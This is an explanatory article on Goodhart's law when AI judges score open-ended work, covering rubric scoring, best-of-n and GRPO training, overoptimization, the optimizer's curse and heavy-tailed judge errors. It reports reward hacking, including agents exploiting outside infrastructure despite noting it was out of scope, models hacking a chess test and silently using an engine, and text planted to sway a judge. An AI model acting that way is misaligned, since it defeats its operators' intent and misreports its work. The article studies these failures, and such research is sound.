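# Goodhart's law in open-ended tasks scored by AI judges

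## Open-ended tasks, AI judges and scores used as targets

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 for monetary policy, and researchers in artificial intelligence now apply it to the scores they use to train and select models. The problem is hard to avoid with essays, research reports, medical advice and other work that no program can simply mark right or wrong. Researchers often have a language model grade such work, then adjust the system that produces it until the grades go up. Grades and quality may rise together at first, but the grades can then keep rising while quality stalls or falls.

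### Tasks without an answer key

Many language models gain part of their skill through reinforcement learning. In this training, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned higher rewards. In programming and mathematics, a mechanical check can supply the rewards. *RubricHub* (2026) gives two examples, unit tests for code and checks that a mathematical solution is correct. It also notes that this approach needs a clear ground truth, which many tasks lack.

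An open-ended task has many acceptable outputs and no answer key or mechanical test of success. Two good replies to a patient who asks about recurring headaches may share almost no sentences. Quality also has several parts, and *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) lists factuality, relevance, completeness, organization and style among them. A reply can be accurate but badly organized, or pleasant to read but wrong. It can also do only half of what the user asked for, which is why *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues against collapsing different kinds of failure into one outcome.

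People are the obvious graders, but *Grad2Reward* (2026) points out that medical consultations and scientific questions typically require experts. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) calls hiring raters with the expertise to judge long texts notoriously challenging. Hiring cheaper non-experts does not solve the problem, because automatic scorers already outperform them in many cases.

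Even willing experts could not grade as many outputs as training requires. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to follow general instructions, with a batch size of 1,024 and up to 1,200 training steps. This required grading at least 1.2 million outputs in about 120 hours, or nearly three every second. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about fifty years of full-time work.

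Human grading can also delay agents, which are models that work through long tasks in many steps, using tools such as web search or a code editor. An agent may redraft a report dozens of times overnight, and if each draft needs a grade before the next one can start, the agent has to wait for a human grader every time.

Researchers therefore turn to an AI judge, a language model that they prompt to score or compare outputs. Many papers use the term "LLM-as-a-judge", and some call the judge a verifier. Judging at this scale still takes a lot of computing power, and Liu and colleagues set aside as many machines for their more elaborate judges as for the training itself. But a laboratory can buy more computers more easily than it can find more specialists with time to judge.

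### Three forms of AI judging

In the simplest form of AI judging, the judge scores one output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the judge writing out its reasoning before the number. If the task is to explain inflation to teenagers, the judge might write that the text is accurate but never explains "purchasing power", and give it a 7.

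When a judge scores in whole numbers, many outputs get the same score. Liu and colleagues, who used a scale from 0 to 9, got finer scores from the same judge by averaging all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If a judge assigns a probability of 60 percent to a 7 and 40 percent to an 8, the output scores 7.4.

A judge can also compare two outputs. Given two explanations of inflation, it might pick the second because it follows the price of a bus ticket over ten years. When comparing, the judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, but the number of judgments grows quickly with the number of outputs. Scoring eight outputs separately takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on single scores for this reason.

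The third form uses a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that a judge checks one by one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the usual arrangement for open-ended questions. Each question comes with its own criteria. For each criterion $c_k$, with weight $w_k$, the judge returns a verdict $z_k$ of true or false, and the score for a question $x$ and an output $o$ is

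$$r(x,o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

The numerator adds up the weights of the criteria that the output meets, and the denominator is the highest total it could reach. Faults have negative weights. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever, and the rubric has four items: the answer lists warning signs that call for a doctor (weight 5), explains that medicine doses depend on body weight (3), asks how old the child is (2), and recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children (−4). An answer that lists the warning signs and asks the child's age scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. If it also recommends aspirin, its score drops to 0.3.

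Zhang and colleagues found that researchers commonly call the judge separately for each criterion and have it write a short critique before its verdict. They also tested judges that gave the verdict first, rated each criterion from 0 to 10, or assessed all the criteria in a single call. These choices changed both the accuracy of the judgments and the results of training on them.

In another variant, the judge rates the output against a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this particularly for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. An open-ended task can be done well in many ways, and a single reference answer can show only one of them.

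### How a score gets optimized

The intended goal of a task is what the researcher who sets it wants from the work, including what nobody wrote down. The judge's grade is a proxy score, a measurable number that the researcher optimizes in place of the intended goal. Most optimization methods are forms of hill-climbing, which means they repeatedly change something and keep the changes that raise the score, though they differ in what they change.

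In best-of-n, the model generates n outputs for the same request, the judge scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring output. The model itself doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues tried this and two related methods: revision, in which the model rewrites its answer under the judge's guidance, and beam search, in which the judge helps decide which partial answers to continue.

Reinforcement learning changes the model, which researchers call the policy and treat as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Both Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with eight outputs per prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from the judge's score for each output, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8 become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update then makes the output that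 scored 8 more likely and the one that scored 4 less likely.

Only score differences within the group affect training, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every output gets the same score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* observes that a judge's comments may identify specific strengths and failures, but standard training uses only the final score.

A researcher can also keep the model fixed and search for a better prompt. A program tries many versions of the instructions, has the judge score each version's outputs, and keeps the version with the highest average score. An agent can raise its score within a single session, without a training procedure, if it can see the score and has time to revise and resubmit its work.

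Optimization pressure is how strongly any of these methods selects or trains outputs for a high proxy score. It grows with n in best-of-n, and with the number of training steps, prompts or resubmissions in the other methods. Researchers can limit it, for instance with GRPO's optional penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model, though Liu and colleagues left this penalty out by default because it did not improve their results. A run is one continuous training job or one session of AI agents working toward a score.

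### Reporting a score and selecting by it

Once a researcher starts to optimize a score, it no longer means quite what it did, even if the prompt, the judge and the arithmetic all stay the same.

Suppose a judge adds one point to any essay with section headings, whether or not they help the reader, and one essay in ten has them. If a researcher uses this judge to measure the average quality of a thousand essays, the result will be about 0.1 points too high, which hardly matters. But suppose the researcher uses it for best-of-16 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of sixteen essays, and the essays are otherwise equally good. About 81 percent of the time, at least one of the sixteen has headings, and an essay with headings wins. The average error in the winning score is therefore about 0.8 points, even though the winning essays are no better than the rest.

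Gehrmann's paper is about these two roles. Researchers use an evaluation metric to measure how good a model is, and a reward model to train one. Both take a text and return a number for its quality, and some scorers have served in both roles. For example, researchers introduced BLEURT as a metric for generated text, tested it against other metrics, and later tried it as a reward. But the people who build the two kinds of scorer read little of each other's work. Gehrmann found that citations between the fields made up less than 10 percent of the total.

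He wants the two fields to share methods, but he also argues that one kind of scorer cannot replace the other because of Goodhart's law. The early history of the field supports his argument. Before language models could act as judges, researchers scored translations and summaries by how many words they shared with a human-written text. When other researchers used this overlap as a reward, their models learned to produce text that scored well but did not read fluently. Researchers already knew the weaknesses of word overlap, and training made them much worse.

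For this reason, careful experiments include a reference score, a more trusted but still imperfect measure used to check the proxy and kept out of the optimization. Zhang and colleagues trained their policies on the verdicts of two smaller models, then graded the results with a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which they had not used to train the policies. Their grading also used held-out evaluation, meaning tasks or scores that researchers keep out of the optimization.

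Some papers call the reference score "gold", which can mislead readers into thinking it comes from human experts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the "gold-standard" judge is a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, and Zhang and colleagues took their "gold labels" from a majority vote of three models. A policy can learn to exploit such a judge, as some of Liu and colleagues' policies did.

### Goodhart's law

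Goodhart formulated the law while working at the Bank of England. Around 1970 the Bank had found a fairly stable statistical relationship in British data between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. This was one of its arguments for giving up direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since a stable relationship would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart blamed much of the failure on the new policy itself, under which banks began to compete for deposits by offering higher interest rates, so the money supply grew much faster than the old relationship predicted.

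Goodhart drew the general lesson in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that any regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it in order to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper the following year, lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart (2006) used the same words three decades later in an article on the European Central Bank.

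The better-known version comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She had examinations in mind, according to *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar law by the 1970s: the more officials base decisions on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor.

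AI papers usually quote Strathern's sentence and credit it to Goodhart. Goodhart's own wording fits AI judges better because it identifies what breaks, which is an observed regularity. A researcher tests a judge on a collection of ordinary outputs and finds that those with higher scores are mostly better. Nobody selected those outputs or trained a model to produce them for a high score. Optimization produces a different kind of output, for which the regularity may not hold, even if the judge is still as accurate as it was on the original collection.

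When this happens in training, researchers call it overoptimization, meaning that the proxy score is still rising while the reference score has stopped rising or is falling. Liu and colleagues saw it in policies they trained with simpler judges, which gave a score without reasoning first. As training went on, those judges' scores kept rising while the gold-standard judge's scores began to drop. A related term, reward hacking, means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the intended goal.

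Goodhart wrote "tend to", which leaves room for exceptions. Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-n, revision and beam search all improved their models' answers, so moderate selection by an AI judge can work as intended. The law also gives no mechanism. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, treat misleading benchmark scores and misleading training rewards as related cases of a proxy that diverges from its target under optimization. They add that the law has several variants and that the symptoms alone do not reveal which of them is at work. When a score diverges from quality, the cause may be chance errors, outputs unlike any the judge had encountered before, or a policy that exploits the judge.

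## The researcher's goal and the part of it a score can state

A score can also diverge from quality because the researcher never fully stated what she wanted. Suppose Ana, who works for a city council, asks a model for an evidence-based report on whether the city's secondary schools should start an hour later. An AI judge scores the drafts, and she keeps the highest-scoring one. The judge works from her written instructions, which can fall short of her goal in four ways.

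The researcher may know what she wants but describe it badly to the judge. Suppose she wants published research behind every important claim, but tells the judge to reward reports that "cite many studies". A draft with forty citations then beats one with twelve, even if none of the forty supports its central claim. Once she notices, she can fix this by rewriting one line.

Part of the researcher's goal may be so obvious to her that she never thinks to write it down. The studies the report cites have to exist, and they have to have found what the report says they found. A human assistant would know this without being told, but a judge that sees only the text of the report may give an invented citation the same credit as a real one.

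Ana may also discover part of her goal only when she reads the drafts. The first ones accurately summarize good studies from American towns where most pupils ride a school bus. She then realizes she needs to know whether the findings apply to a city where pupils walk or take the tram. She couldn't have put this in her instructions because she hadn't thought of it yet.

Finally, people may disagree about the goal. One council member accepts only controlled trials as evidence, while another thinks a report must include testimony from teachers and parents because they know most. No wording will satisfy both, so either someone has to choose between the two views or the council needs two scores.

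### Construct validity

A score has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. The "construct" is the quality they have in mind, which in Ana's case is being evidence-based. A score can be consistent without being valid. A judge that only counts citations will give the same report the same score every time, and several such judges will agree perfectly.

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model split the rubrics of three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and reworded selected clauses to make them clearer, with no human grades to guide it. Afterwards, the AI judges agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

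A more direct test is to change the criterion and see whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench, using a small model to rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite while keeping the conversation and answer the same. A judge that applies the criterion should reverse its verdict, but this happened in only 16.8 percent of cases with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2 percent with answers from LLaMA. Some of the failures may come from the test itself. An answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "warns against aspirin", so the verdict should not always flip. That probably doesn't explain failures in more than two thirds of cases. More likely, the judge often graded its general impression of the answer.

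The wording of the criteria affects how closely an AI judge agrees with human graders. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared several versions of the same rubrics for research reports like Ana's. Adding short, concrete examples, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, increased agreement. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by 15 to 20 percent, probably because the longer wording changed the meaning and emphasis. So Ana would do better to name one study she considers good evidence than to ask a model to elaborate on "evidence-based".

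These experiments use agreement with people as the standard, but people's judgments are also flawed. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators were more satisfied with model answers that had more depth and more references, even when the answers' credibility was questionable. They also merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. When they gave the same score, they explained it differently, so evaluators who agree on a score may still disagree about the goal. Researchers often skip more basic checks too. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

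### Criteria drift

Ana's discovery about the trams is an example of criteria drift, a term Shankar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Who Validates the Validators?* for graders changing their criteria as they grade. They had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a task, generates several automatic checks for each criterion, and keeps the checks that best match the user's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine practitioners with experience building such systems tried it for up to 40 minutes each. The modest default task was to extract up to three well-known entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence.

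Even here, participants added new criteria as they read more outputs and reinterpreted the ones they already had. Several went back to change earlier grades. One of the two participants who graded outputs before choosing any criteria said they had found "some rules that aren't included in the prompt" while grading. Another, who had chosen criteria first, regretted it and thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the automatic checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

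A single short session with nine volunteers can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is or whether criteria eventually settle. Drift also may not always be an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern among domain experts and lay users, who became more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. The paper suggests that they may have been overfitting to peculiarities of those outputs rather than discovering what they wanted. It reports that language models asked to write criteria have the same problem.

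Ana can check which of the two has happened by trying her criteria on a fresh batch of drafts. If the criterion about trams still separates useful reports from useless ones, she has learned something about her goal. If she added a criterion about table layout because one draft had an ugly table, it will probably do little to separate them. In either case, she has to regrade the old drafts whenever she changes the criteria, because otherwise a rise in the score may only reflect the new criteria.

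Models can take over part of this work. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares outputs during training and adds criteria drawn from the comparison, such as whether evidence backs the details. But a comparison can reveal only differences between the outputs. If every draft relies on American studies, comparing them won't bring up the trams.

### What counts as reward hacking

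The usual, broad definition of reward hacking leaves out what the model understood, and much of the dispute over the term is about whether that should matter.

Suppose Ana's winning draft contains forty citations, most of them irrelevant. The same text could have come about in three ways. If she asked for as many citations as possible, the model did what she asked, and her metric was wrong from the start. If she asked for a "well-documented" report and the model took this to mean one with many citations, it misunderstood her. If the model had worked out that she wanted sound support for each claim but padded the report because padding scores well, it knowingly worked against her goal. Many people reserve the term "reward hacking" for this last case.

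The right fix depends on whether the model misunderstood the request. Ana can correct a misreading with a clearer request, but that helps much less if the model already understood the old one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this point in 2026 about models that act against their operator's wishes, saying that a model that fails to recognize a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and goes ahead.

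Sometimes a model leaves direct evidence of what it understood. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while pursuing goals they had been given. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, quotes from their reasoning log: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The agents had not misread the task, since they recognized that the exploit was outside its intended scope.

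A model may also depart from the goal without misreading it or deciding to violate it. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes instilled by rewards from a flexible pursuit of reward. A model that earned high rewards for citations during training might keep adding them out of habit, even when a user asks it not to.

#### The chess experiment

Chess has become a standard test for this question because people generally know what playing fairly means. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to beat a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often hacked the test without being prompted to. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

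In November 2026, Minh Hoang repeated a later version of the test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*). The instructions told the model that this was an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" against the best algorithms, and that only a win would score. The model had access to the chess engine Stockfish, and the instructions did not forbid using it. Astra used it in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

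Hoang then asked what "your ability" means for a model that OpenAI trains to use tools. He linked the phrase to a short definition requiring the judgments under test to come from the model's own thinking. Astra read the definition, did not use the engine, and lost all five games. Hoang then tried 41 prompt configurations three times each to find the smallest change that would work, and ran the five most promising ones ten more times.

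| How the instructions described what was being tested | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with a paragraph defining it | 0 of 5 |
| "own reasoning" instead of "ability" | 1 of 10 |
| a linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| a linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The samples are small, but a drop from 20 of 20 to 1 of 10 is far too large to be chance. Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one, and that his result weakens the case that Astra knowingly broke one.

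It weakens the case, though perhaps less than it seems. A player who understood the purpose of the test but was happy to exploit any loophole would also have used the engine while the wording allowed it and stopped once the wording ruled it out. Astra's silence about the engine doesn't settle the matter either, since Astra may have been hiding its use or may have seen nothing unusual in using a tool. A better test would be to describe the setup to Astra in a separate conversation and ask whether the person running it would want the engine used. If Astra reliably answered no, it would be hard to argue that it had honestly misread the task.

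In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that the distinction doesn't help users much. Hoang could try dozens of phrasings and see which one worked, but someone who gives an AI a practical task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend and not something they forgot to forbid.

The scoring rule was also flawed. It rewarded a win however Astra obtained it, and a win is poor evidence of the model's own skill when it could use an engine. The person who wrote the test assumed that "ability" excluded outside help, just as Ana assumed that the studies would exist. Astra's 19 wins were reward hacking on the broad definition, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were on the narrow one.

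### The argument against maximizing any proxy

Ana might respond to all this by improving her instructions until little is missing. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an argument that even a small omission can be costly if she then pushes the score as high as it will go. In his model, which he takes from the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the state of the world has several features, and each contributes to how good things are. The proxy depends on only some of them. More of any feature costs resources, resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible value. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

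1. Maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value.
2. It is bad if all of those features are at their lowest value.
3. So maximizing the proxy is bad.

The first premise is a theorem in the model, with a short proof. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while some omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the proxy unchanged but frees some resources, which can go into a feature the proxy includes. The proxy then rises, so it was not at its maximum.

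The second premise needs more support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a technical condition called Compactness, which Neth rejects because it rules out any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get, and because it does not guarantee that optimization makes things worse. He offers two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every best possible state, so maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Under the stronger condition, Actual Balance, some omitted feature is already above its minimum, and any state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

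Neth has a numerical example that fits Ana's report. Let $x$ be how well the report documents its claims, which her judge scores, and $y$ how relevant it is to her city, which the judge ignores. True quality is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below zero, and limited effort imposes the constraint

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The first draft has documentation $x = 3$ and relevance $y = 3$, so its quality is 6. Spare effort can raise documentation to about 3.58 without reducing relevance, which brings quality to 6.58. After that, every gain in documentation takes effort away from relevance. When $x$ reaches 4, $y$ has fallen to 2 and quality is back at 6. The proxy, the judge's score, peaks when $x$ is about 4.25 and $y$ is zero, so its last quarter-point gain lowers quality by 1.75 points, to 4.25.

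The outcome also depends on where she starts. With a poor first draft, at $x = 2$ and $y = 2$, quality starts at 4, and even maximizing the proxy improves it slightly. Actual Balance does not hold in this case.

The best reply to Neth is that nobody has to maximize the proxy. His theorem describes where optimization ends up in the long run, and Ana can stop long before that. In the example, she would do best to stop when documentation reaches 3.58. Neth accepts this and recommends optimizing the proxy until things get worse, then building a better proxy and repeating the process. But this requires knowing whether true quality is rising or falling, and the judge's score can't show that because it keeps rising past 3.58 as steadily as before. Ana needs another source of information that is sensitive to relevance, such as a reference score or her own reading of the drafts.

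The first premise can also be challenged for written work. The theorem assumes that every feature uses up resources, but some good qualities of a text come from the same work. Checking what a study actually found makes a report better documented, and it may also reveal that the study took place in a town full of school buses. The more that improving the scored qualities also improves the omitted ones, the less Neth's argument applies. He also considers changing the proxy as optimization proceeds, which is roughly what Ana does when she adds a criterion about trams. He agrees that this can help, but says that even a set of proxies will miss features that nobody can measure.

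### Simpler metrics in narrow domains

Acemoglu thinks AI companies cause cheating, overconfidence and flattery by training general models on imperfect metrics such as user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark results. He also suspects, though he says nobody can be sure, that each round of training for one task changes the whole model and may distort its behavior elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence". He proposes confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, and training them on simpler metrics that are harder to game.

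There is a good case for simple metrics and narrow domains. The metrics are easier to inspect, and the domains leave fewer ways to raise a score by unexpected means. If Ana's judge only had to check whether each cited study exists and supports the sentence that cites it, she could verify a sample of its verdicts in an afternoon. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) argues that the restrictions on use would hold back experimentation and leave it to a few people. He would rather deal with the distortions as they appear.

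Neither of them solves Ana's problem. A simpler metric usually leaves out more of the goal, and by Neth's argument a strong optimizer sacrifices whatever is left out. Making a metric harder to game doesn't make it more complete. Mathematics has some of the targets that are easiest to check in any field, yet 25 Fields Medal winners declared in September 2026 that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, as the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026).

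Legal work, Acemoglu's example, has the same difficulty. A program can check whether a brief cites real cases and meets the court's page limit, but it is an open-ended question whether the argument is likely to persuade a judge and whether it serves what the client wants. Acemoglu asks whose objectives AI should serve, and a lawyer and a client may well give different answers.

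## Why choosing the highest score widens the gap

Even if Ana's instructions left nothing out, her judge would still score some drafts too high and others too low. The highest-scoring draft would probably be one it overrates, like the essays that won because of their section headings. As she compares more drafts, the gap between the winning draft's score and its quality tends to grow. Quality itself may keep rising, stall or fall, depending on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

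### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and its proxy, and notes that several often operate at once.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. Ana's judge might give the same draft a 6 on one call and an 8 on the next. If she picks the highest-scoring of fifty similar drafts, she will probably get one whose score was raised by luck. No choice of measure avoids this entirely, since every inexact measure has some noise.

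In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches outputs unlike those anyone tested the score on, where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Among drafts of three to eight pages, the longer ones may well be better because they cover more evidence. A judge that has learned this pattern will also score forty pages higher than eight. Sometimes the judge's rule was only a simplification that worked for ordinary texts. In other cases the relationship itself changes at some point, for instance when a report gets so long that no council member will read it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because typical outputs give no sign of the change.

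Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. People who know a subject well tend to cite more studies and write better reports. If Ana tells the model to add citations, she gets the citations without the knowledge that usually comes with them. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained to answer legal questions. After training, its answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 test questions had fallen by 43 percentage points.

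Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. If Ana pays a consultancy according to the judge's score, the consultancy could add a sentence to its report assuring the judge that the report meets every criterion. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives a cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes. Reinforcement learning also rewards a policy for its score, but the chess experiment left open questions such as whether a policy has goals of its own.

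The variants need different remedies. Averaging several calls to the judge reduces noise, but it won't correct the score of the forty-page report, which the judge will overrate on every call.

### How much of a high score is real

The regressional case has simple mathematics. Let $G$ be a draft's true quality and $E$ the judge's error, so that the score is $M = G + E$. Assume that $G$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, and measure both from their averages, so that their means are zero. To find the quality that Ana should expect from a draft with score $m$, choose a number $b$ that makes $G - bM$ uncorrelated with $M$:

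$$\text{cov}(G - bM,\, M) = \text{var}(G) - b\,[\text{var}(G) + \text{var}(E)] = 0$$

For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent. Learning the score therefore reveals nothing about $G - bM$, whose average stays at zero, and the expected quality is $bm$:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\text{var}(G)}{\text{var}(G) + \text{var}(E)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of the points a score has above the average reflect real quality. If quality has twice the standard deviation of the error, and so four times the variance, 80 percent of those points do.

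Suppose Ana generates 100 drafts, and both quality and error have a standard deviation of one point. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 3.5 points above average. Half of that, about 1.8 points, is better quality, and the other half is luck. The same calculation for other numbers of drafts gives:

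| Drafts compared | Winner's score above average | Winner's quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The gap between score and quality widens down the table, but quality keeps improving. With a perfect judge, Ana would have picked a draft 2.5 points above average from the first hundred. With the noisy judge, Ana still gets about 70 percent of that gain.

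The result is very different if the texts are all equally good. Suppose an AI agent submits one unchanged report 150 times to a judge that scores out of 100 and whose independent noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance of $G$ is zero, so the formula gives an expected improvement of zero. Yet the highest of 150 draws lies about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the best score about 8 points above the average. A chart of the best score so far would show a gain of about 4.6 points after ten submissions, 6.7 after fifty and 8 after 150. The chart would look like that of a system learning quickly at first and then more slowly, so judge noise is a practical problem when agents can resubmit their work.

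### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from business choices. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The result does not depend on normal distributions. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let draft A have the highest score and draft B the highest true quality. A's score is at least as high as B's, and its quality is at most as high, so the judge overrates A by at least as much as it overrates B. An unbiased judge overrates B by zero on average, because B is chosen by quality, not by score, so it overrates A by zero or more on average.

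The disappointment is larger when the options are similar. Smith and Winkler put it at 0.85 standard deviations of the noise for three equally good options and 1.54 for ten. When the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, it drops to 0.22, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time. The problem is therefore worse in the later stages of hill-climbing, when most candidates are small revisions of the same text and differ little in quality.

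Errors that all the options share do less damage, because only differences between the errors can change which option wins. If the judge scores every one of Ana's drafts too high by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

Public rankings of models have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes on pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best result. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Part of the gain is real if the variants differ in quality, but testing many variants can also put a company with a weaker family of models ahead of a competitor that submits only once.

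Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate skeptically and combining it with what one expected beforehand, as the regression formula does when it pulls a score toward the average. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat for this reason. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. This is less of an obstacle for an AI judge than for a business decision, because a researcher can measure the judge's noise by scoring the same text repeatedly.

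The correction can change which draft wins only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose draft quality averages 6 points with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in a single call also has a standard deviation of 1. A draft that got a 9 from one call has an expected quality of 7.5, while one that averaged 8.5 over ten independent calls has an expected quality of about 8.3 and is the better choice.

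### Why the tails of the error matter

Whether stronger selection keeps bringing improvement depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If errors are normally distributed, stronger selection always brings some further improvement, but with other distributions it may bring none.

If Ana keeps only texts that score above some bar, a good text with quality 1 can pass with one point less of judge error than a poor text with quality 0. The table shows how many times more likely the good text is to pass than the poor one under three kinds of error: normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, exponential errors with a mean of 1, and power-law errors, where the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ once $x$ exceeds 1.

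| Bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 290 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 40,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

As the bar rises, the good text's advantage grows without limit if errors are normally distributed and stays the same if they are exponentially distributed. If errors follow a power law, the advantage disappears, because a text that passes a very high bar almost certainly had a very large error, and one point of quality made little difference. In the power-law case, if half of all texts are good, 89 percent of those above a bar of 2 are good, but only 57 percent of those above a bar of 11.

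El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the general pattern using the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring options. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation goes to zero, so that further optimization is useless, and strong Goodhart when it turns negative and further optimization does harm. When quality has an upper limit and errors are exponential, average quality levels off. With power-law errors, it rises and then drops sharply, back to the level of a random choice.

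They also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, one should keep at least the top 49 percent of options, and keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is far too strict for a judge with normally distributed errors. In the example with 100 drafts, the correlation was only 0.71, and choosing the top 1 percent still raised quality by 1.8 standard deviations.

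#### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting model usually measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy that produces output $x$ with probability $P(x)$, where the starting model produces it with probability $Q(x)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

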